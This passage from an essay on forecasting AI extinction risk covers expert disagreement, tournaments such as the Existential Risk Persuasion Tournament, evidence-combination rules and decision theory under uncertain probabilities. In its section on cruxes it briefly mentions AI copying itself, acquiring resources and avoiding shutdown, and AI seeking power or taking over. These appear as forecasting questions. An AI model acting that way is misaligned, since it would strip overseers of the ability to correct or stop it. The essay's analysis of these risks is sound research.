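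Adding a catch-all for unlisted futures lowers one's credence in extinction only if those futures are less likely than the listed ones to end in extinction. Suppose someone lists possible futures and assigns 5% of the probability to those that end in extinction. She then decides that her list covers only 70% of the total probability, so the listed futures now contribute 3.5% to her credence in extinction. If none of the unlisted futures end in extinction, her total is 3.5%. If 5% of their probability belongs to futures that do, her total is still 5%, and if 20% does, it rises to 9.5%.

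People who worry about AI have spent years listing ways it could kill everyone, so they may have missed more good outcomes than bad ones. But unlisted harms do turn up. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and two researchers first warned in 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Neither consideration supports a number. If she has no idea how deadly the unlisted futures are, her credence in extinction should run from 3.5% to 33.5%.

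### Making the list longer

Carpenter and colleagues want to shrink the catch-all by having one team write scenarios and underwriters put figures on them. They start from an existing exercise under American terrorism insurance law. Insurers read a scenario in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and they estimate what they would have to pay. Because no such attack has happened, the exercise counters what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen.

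In the proposed system, the organisers would publish each story with its estimates, take account of any real events since, and write another story. Suppose AI accidents of a familiar kind happen once in ten years and cost $1 billion each, or $100 million a year on average. If underwriters give a newly imagined accident a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $500 billion, it adds $500 million a year, bringing the total to $600 million. Anyone who looked only at past accidents would have estimated a sixth of that.

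The procedure could also reduce exaggerated fears, because people would have to spell out an alarming story before anyone assessed it. But insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly estimate losses, while Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities. The chance of that exact bomb on that street corner is practically zero, so the underwriters would have to decide how wide a class of attacks the story represents. If they assessed only the specific stories, they would repeat the mistake of calling an outcome unlikely because each way it could happen is unlikely.

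The procedure also cannot show how much is still missing. In the model, no one forgets an imagined event, so the list keeps growing, but it may still leave out the most important danger.

### Criticism instead of credence

Critical rationalists reject credences altogether. Popper, who founded the school, held that evidence can refute a theory but can't make it probable. He thought scientists should propose bold theories and try to refute them. On this view, high probability isn't a merit in a theory, since the easiest way to make a theory probable is to claim very little, and "It will rain somewhere tomorrow" is more probable than any substantive theory of the weather.

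Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future knowledge. He added that other predictions about society are still possible, such as an economist's forecast that certain conditions will have a certain effect.

The physicist David Deutsch applied the argument to human survival in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He objected to the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century, and called such estimates prophecy.

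If this argument works against "50%", it works against "unlikely" too. Our survival may depend on whether people learn to control very powerful AI before they learn to build it, and nobody can predict when they will learn either. Deutsch is an optimist who thinks people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve. But that doesn't mean they will solve it in time, and a forecast that they will is a forecast about the growth of knowledge.

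Vaden Masrani, one of the two podcasters who objected to Alexander's 50% rule, explains how to make decisions without credences in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of a written exchange with an effective altruist. He says a person should think up several options, criticise them as hard as possible, have others criticise them too, and choose the one that survives best, adding new options along the way. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested working part-time or taking a leave of absence, rather than weigh quitting against staying.

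Alexander argues that a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land will put the army on alert, but not the banana plantations, and that this reveals a judgement about what the aliens will probably do. Masrani answers that the president simply rejects the plantation idea because it would accomplish nothing. This describes fairly well how people think, but the president can't know that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing, since the aliens might want bananas. He dismisses that possibility because it is far-fetched, and it is hard to explain what "far-fetched" means without appealing to something like a low credence.

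If more than one option survives criticism, Masrani advises continuing to criticise until only one is left. But the saucer lands within 24 hours, and the president may still have two options by then.

The method doesn't support complacency about AI. Masrani thinks people need to act on the risk, because his own first decision, to do nothing, didn't survive criticism from Yudkowsky, Alexander and others. But he rejects Ord's starting point of roughly even odds that AI will outperform humans at almost everything within a century. He imagines another expert replying that the chance is only 0.00001%, and says nobody would learn anything from the exchange. The same objection applies to anyone who offers a low number without an argument.

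The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly objects that no outcome can show a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. By contrast, the London merchant John Graunt calculated in 1662 that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure against parish records. The essay also rejects the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0%, because nobody can rule out an event when its conditions haven't been tested. It recommends testing narrower claims, for example that a certain kind of training makes AI systems deceptive.

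Tests like these are useful whatever one thinks of p(doom). But if the problem with "30%" is that nothing can refute it, "unlikely" has the same problem. The Cosmos Institute itself says AI risk deserves attention.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

Some critics of p(doom) accept Bayes' rule but think a precise probability of extinction by AI is an illusion. They call a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value for it, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers agree about gravity and keep getting measurements that bear directly on the danger. A probability can be canonical even if the event has never happened before. The inhabitants of a planet that nothing had ever hit could still work out what a moon-sized object would do to it.

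People disagree about which mechanisms matter for AI risk, and much of the evidence fits all their theories. Suppose a pessimist thinks the probability that AI will eventually kill everyone is 90%, and an optimist thinks it is 1%. Both agree that the chance of a year without a serious accident is 95% if AI will eventually kill everyone and 97% if it won't. After such a year, the pessimist's probability of extinction falls to 89.8% and the optimist's to 0.98%.

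Some evidence may drive the pessimist and the optimist further apart. If a new model finds thousands of security flaws in software, the pessimist may see a dangerous ability while the optimist sees a tool for repairing the flaws. Views about AI rest on beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, which people can test all the time, but such tests will bring the two sides together only where their views predict different things.

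The suggested remedy is to agree in advance on warning signs and what they would mean. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist agree that a certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing within five years if the danger is real, and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the sign doesn't appear, the pessimist's probability that the danger is real falls to 79% and the optimist's to 0.4%. If it does appear, the pessimist's rises to 99% and the optimist's to 11%. If five independent signs of this kind all failed to appear, the pessimist's would fall to about 11%. The hard part is getting the two to agree on the 60% and 5% figures.

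The two sides also have to be talking about the same event. Extinction is fairly clear, but "the permanent loss of humanity's potential" isn't, since no amount of waiting can establish that a loss is permanent.

Even if no single number is justified, some numbers are better than others. The reasonable frameworks set limits, and someone who can't choose between them could hold a credal set, which is a set of probability functions, with one from each framework. Extinction by asteroid can safely be called unlikely because all the frameworks agree that it is. An optimist can also call extinction by AI unlikely, but that judgment mostly reflects the framework she uses.

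### Counting the evidence on each side

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts two questions besides the usual one about probability: how strong is the evidence that an AI catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? He draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence in which the two answers needn't add up to 100%.

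His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The two figures differ because three sides are hidden. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

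Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. Experts with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both report a probability of 25%, though the second knows almost nothing. With no evidence on either side, the probability is 0/0, or undefined, which seems appropriate.

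To combine two experts, multiply each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's. If one expert's numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and the other's are [0.20, 0.80, 0], the products are:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Under Yager's rule, the conflict counts as ignorance, so the Belief in catastrophe is 3% and its Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

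The answer also depends heavily on what the experts meant. An expert who says "15%" may have evidence against catastrophe that justifies the other 85%, or may not know how to assign that 85%.

| What the two experts mean by "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
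| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

All these results assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, multiplication counts the evidence twice, and Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead.

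He admits that the rules can have paradoxical results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Both give the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule, much more sensibly, gives it a Belief of 0.01% and assigns almost all the weight to ignorance. Experts disagree almost as sharply about AI, which is a reason to be wary of any method that discards their disagreement.

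Lohn also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities. His two extra questions are still useful, because people often call extinction unlikely on the grounds that there is little evidence AI will kill everyone. Little evidence for extinction means a low Belief, but calling it unlikely requires a low Plausibility, which takes evidence against it. Someone who has seen only three sides of the die has a Belief of 1/6 in a star even if all three hidden sides have one.

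## Can anyone's skill at forecasting extinction be tested?

Someone who can't weigh the evidence about extinction herself could adopt the estimates of people who have judged other uncertain questions well. This makes sense only if their skill carries over to extinction, where nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction that it would happen. Psychologists have measured forecasting skill on questions with known answers for decades, but they have much less evidence that it carries over to extinction.

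### Forecasts for the next year

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. On average, the experts did no better than someone who gave every listed outcome the same chance, and they did worse than simple statistical rules.

Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments with about 500 questions on world affairs, most of them resolved within a year. His team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". According to *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, about 70% of them kept that status the following year. By luck alone, about 2% would have. Superforecasters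 looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

Tournaments like these often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

The tournaments also let researchers test whether exact percentages contain information that a rough phrase would lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to a few coarse values, including values that matched the phrases recommended to American intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on very high or low forecasts, short time horizons, or the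 choice of scoring rule. So Kay's complaint about false precision fails for forecasts of this kind, at least when good forecasters make them.

The effect of rounding on accuracy is harder to measure at the probabilities people give for extinction. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone reports *r*, rounding adds (*p* − *r*)² to their expected Brier score. Rounding 63% to 75% adds 0.0144. Rounding 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.00008, even though it multiplies the risk by ten. A study that scores mostly everyday probabilities can therefore show that "63%" is a better forecast than "likely" without showing that anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%.

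Superforecasters are still doing well. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in 2026 they led ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells their forecasts, but concedes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### Forecasts over decades

Very few people have made numerical forecasts and then waited twenty-five years for the results. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues graded forecasts from his files, made in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

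Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage in forecasting border changes, where accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons. So some knowledge stays useful for decades. But a specialist in 1988 could study the countries that had already built a bomb, and only a limited number of others had the means or the motive. The study doesn't show whether specialists would have done as well on a kind of event with no earlier cases.

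Old forecasts about technology are more relevant to AI. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel check the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and it judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications had, which Albright attributed to long, steady trends that Kahn and Wiener could extend.

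"Very likely" should mean a probability well above half, so the list as a whole was overconfident. But this is only one list, and most old forecasts are harder to grade. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasters had seldom stated a probability or defined the event clearly enough to be scored. The historical record is therefore too poor to show whether long-range forecasting can work.

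### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to combine superforecasters' skill with specialists' knowledge. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the plan was to bring the two groups together, offer prizes for accuracy, and let them converge on good estimates, but they didn't converge.

The full report counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, though *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two group sizes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over several stages. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

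Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

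The experts in the last two rows are specialists in AI and in nuclear war. A quarter of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. These figures differ by a factor of 48, whereas the medians for AI specialists and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more and a quarter gave a figure close to zero. Anyone who wants to defer to experts must therefore still choose which ones to follow.

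*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for others. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is rather than about AI in particular.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which would tend to raise the experts' estimates. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%, which could raise or lower their estimates depending on who left.

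The way a question is asked can also change the answers greatly. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the danger to humanity under one version of the question and 1 in 15 million under another, a 750,000-fold difference. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, but they also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so we can't tell which difference mattered. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because many experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

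Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median probability given for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI. That is only one way the outcome could happen, so it can't be more probable than the outcome itself. As in the car experiment, specifying a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely.

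### Scoring people on one another's answers

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so on the longest-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers. The idea is that careful people tend to reach similar answers, so rewarding participants for matching the group encourages effort. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid policies.

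People who predicted others' answers well gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. If people with that skill also forecast extinction more accurately, their low estimates deserve extra weight. But superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions without knowing more about extinction.

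In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that people very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts couldn't soon be proved wrong. This explanation fits the pattern, but a person could also sincerely expect ordinary progress for a few years and great danger after that.

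Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even so, forecasters with good short-range records evidently don't always give low estimates of the danger from AI.

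### What had happened by 2025

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and superforecasters had underestimated its progress by more.

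| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
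| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because faster progress in language models makes all of them more likely. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

Someone who trusted the two groups equally could average their medians for extinction by AI and get 1.7%. If she then came to trust the experts three times as much as the other group, her estimate would rise to 2.3%. If she trusted them 65 times as much, it would rise to almost 3%. She should raise her estimate this far only if being right about test scores makes a person more likely to be right about extinction.

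Experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did, but this may be partly because experts tend to expect their own field to advance quickly. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' higher expectations therefore made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

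Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is less reassuring about extinction than it seems, because a rule that nothing changes gives extinction a probability of zero. That forecast will be right every time it is scored, since nobody could score it after an extinction.

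The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the short-range questions and compared their views on the dangers by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for a fair part of anyone's score and could hide a modest correlation. Still, the result rules out any simple argument that one side is right because its forecasters were more accurate.

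It also isn't very surprising, because the participants who were most and least worried about AI had agreed closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people expect much the same things to happen by 2025, what happens by then can't do much to settle their disagreement about 2100.

### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and only one danger, AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It asked them how likely AI was, by 2100, to cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

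Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

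Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be even for very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. After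 eight weeks of discussion, they still disagreed about which of these reference classes was better.

The two groups differ much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing and about which bad outcome to expect. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.12% for this century doesn't mean that AI will always be safe.

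A survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. When respondents assumed that someone would build AI by 2070 that could cheaply replace human labour, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The survey covered only some of the tournament's participants, and its two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

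### Could a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record couldn't show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. If they are right, a forecaster with an excellent record could still put the risk of extinction thousands of times too high. The argument is part of their case that governments shouldn't base costly policies on such forecasts.

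They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true chances of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true chance. G does the same, but never gives a chance below 1%. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F scores better than G?

Their main calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true chance is below 1%, and even there the difference is usually tiny. If the floor is ε, F's average advantage per question is about

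ε²/4 = 0.01²/4 = 0.000025

Luck has a much larger effect. A single score varies from question to question with a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between one of F's scores and one of G's has a variance of about 0.5. For a 95% chance that F leads, the number of questions each must answer is roughly

*N* = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor say "on the order of a hundred million" because they leave out the constants. On their own assumptions, the problem is about twenty times worse than they say.

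But the assumption that F and G answer different questions does most of the work. It is like comparing two runners by timing them on different courses. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true chance is 1% or more, and those questions drop out of the comparison. The variance of the difference between their scores then falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, and

*N* = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

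A more careful calculation, which accounts for how few of the unlikely events would happen, gives about 140,000. If the organisers ask only about events with true chances below 1%, they need a hundredth as many.

| How F and G are compared | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions, true chances from 0 to 100% | About 2 billion each |
| The same questions, true chances from 0 to 100% | 110,000 to 140,000 |
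| The same questions, true chances all below 1% | 1,100 to 1,400 |

Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at about a trillion under the Brier score. On the same questions, that also falls to roughly 100,000.

A large exaggeration is even easier to detect. In one example, one forecaster puts the danger from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Suppose they give these same probabilities for each of 300 independent events, and none of the events happens. If the true chances were 1%, the probability of this record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they were one in a million, it would be almost certain. The record therefore favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1.

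So overestimates of rare risks can sometimes be detected, but it is hard to find suitable questions. They have to be clear enough to resolve, resolve soon, and be fairly independent of each other. For example, 300 questions about AI disasters might all depend on whether one method of controlling AI works, which would make them closer to a single question. At one question per century, 300 questions about extinction itself would take 30,000 years.

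Forecasters could build a record on other rare events, such as dam failures, coups and bank collapses. A good record there would show that someone can tell 0.1% from 1%. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts from people when probabilities are very low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

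Even that record might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because her skill depended on polls and past elections, and she has nothing like them for aliens. The correction to their arithmetic doesn't affect this objection, which applies equally to a forecaster with a fine record on dam failures who says that AI is safe.

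Underestimates are easier to expose than overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, but the score rewards reporting the mean, which is the correct probability even when it is far above the median.

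### Events that could separate the camps

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the practical alternative is to look for earlier events to which the two sides assign different probabilities, or that would change their minds. The 2023 study looked for such events, which it called cruxes, among things that could happen by 2030.

To see what a good crux looks like, take a worried person who gives catastrophe 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring result by 2030. If it comes, she will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. These have to average out to her present view, and they do:

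0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Otherwise, the worried group would become somewhat less worried, because AI would have progressed for several more years without this danger appearing.

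On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. That is disappointing, but the rarer answer could change views more than the average suggests. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% is treating the finding as about ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A second, independent finding of the same strength would take her to about 9%, and a third to about 50%, making her more worried than the worried group was in 2023.

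| Possible event | Who would learn most from it |
|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Both groups |
| AI systems visibly seek power in harmful ways | Sceptics |
| People develop new lethal technologies | Sceptics |
| Research on alignment succeeds or stalls | Worried group |
| At least two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year or more | Worried group |

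A war matters to the worried group partly because governments at war might spend heavily on AI and take more risks with it. Most of the other events in the table are demonstrations, which the sceptics in particular said would shift their views where theoretical arguments hadn't. Progress on many ordinary AI tests and the near-term effects of AI on the economy were poor cruxes, because both sides could reconcile them with their existing beliefs. The test results of 2025 are therefore a better guide to who understands the pace of AI than to who is right about extinction.

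More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. Even if sceptics are right about most questions of this kind, it will therefore take many such results to show that their view is better.

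Another highly informative crux for both groups in the 2023 study was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. The organisers think participants mostly assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, a new opinion could spread with little new evidence, or the group could fail to respond to good evidence.

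## What should be done when the probability is disputed?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about a dangerous technology long before forecasters agree on how dangerous it is. They may not need full agreement, though. Take a society that can either go ahead with a new technology or wait. If it goes ahead and all goes well, it gains 1 unit of whatever it values. If the technology causes extinction, it loses 100. Waiting changes nothing. With *p* as the chance that going ahead ends in extinction, the expected value of going ahead is

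(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

Waiting is worth 0, so going ahead is better only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 50% should both want to wait, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If their estimates were instead 0.5% and 2%, which are much closer, the first person should want to go ahead and the second should want to wait.

The loss of 100 is an assumption, and people may dispute it as much as they dispute the probability. The threshold falls to about 0.1% if extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the technology is good, and rises to about 9% if extinction is 10 times as bad.

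### When waiting is dangerous too

Cowen favoured going ahead because the old stasis is ending anyway. In the example, if waiting carries a 5% chance of extinction, its expected value is −5, and going ahead is better whenever 1 − 101*p* is more than −5. This raises the threshold for *p* to 6/101, or about 5.9%. Someone who puts the risk of going ahead at 3% should now favour it, but someone who puts it at 10% should still prefer to wait.

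Even this depends on what the 5% consists of, because *p* has to cover every way a society that goes ahead could die out. If the danger of waiting is nuclear war, and the new technology does nothing to prevent one, a society that goes ahead faces both dangers. In the 95% of cases without a war, going ahead is better only if the technology's own risk is below 1/101, as before. So Cowen needs a reason to think that AI would make the world safer, in addition to his point that it is already dangerous.

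His argument is stronger for a single country or company whose rivals will go ahead whatever it does. Imagine fifty companies, each of which adds 0.4 percentage points to a total risk of 20%. A company that drops out lowers the risk to 19.6%, so its expected value is −19.6. If it stays in, its expected value is −19.2, because its own gain outweighs the danger it adds. Each company therefore does better by staying in, but they all end up with −19.2 when they could have had 0 by agreeing to stop. Each may be right that it can't stop this alone, but that doesn't make the risk acceptable, and it is a reason to seek an agreement.

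### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Perhaps no one can justify a narrower estimate of the risk of going ahead than 0.01% to 20%. The expected value of going ahead then ranges from 0.99 if the risk is 0.01% to −19.2 if it is 20%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities like this one, called a credal set.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The chooser works out the lowest expected value each option could have, and picks the option for which this is highest. The rule fits what people do with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of winning on black could be as low as 0, while the chance on red is certainly a third, so a chooser following the rule bets on red. In the example, the lowest expected value of waiting is 0, or −5 if waiting is dangerous,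 and that of the alternative is −19.2, so the chooser waits in both cases.

This rule is less cautious than one based only on the worst outcome. The worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 100, so a worst-outcome rule would forbid going ahead at any risk above zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would allow it if the top of the range were 0.5%. But under their rule only the top of the range affects the decision, even if most of the evidence supports the low end.

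A second rule, dating from the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the value of going ahead is −9.1, as if the risk were about 10%. The society goes ahead only if the weight on the worst case is below 4.9% when waiting is safe, or below 29.7% when waiting carries a 5% risk. A complete optimist, who gives the worst case no weight, still uses a risk of 0.01%.

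Maximality is more permissive. It rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Going ahead is better at 0.01% and waiting is better at 20%, so the society may do either. A defender of Cowen can use radical uncertainty to show at most that going ahead is permissible, and the same reasoning permits waiting.

Maximality can guide a choice when there are more than two options. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk and reduce the gain by 0.4%. At a risk of 0.01%, going ahead with the precaution is worth 0.991 and going ahead without it is worth 0.990. At 20%, the values are −9.1 and −19.2. The precaution is better at every risk from 0.01% to 20%, so maximality rules out going ahead without it. Someone who treated the risk as zero would see no benefit in the precaution, only the 0.4% loss.

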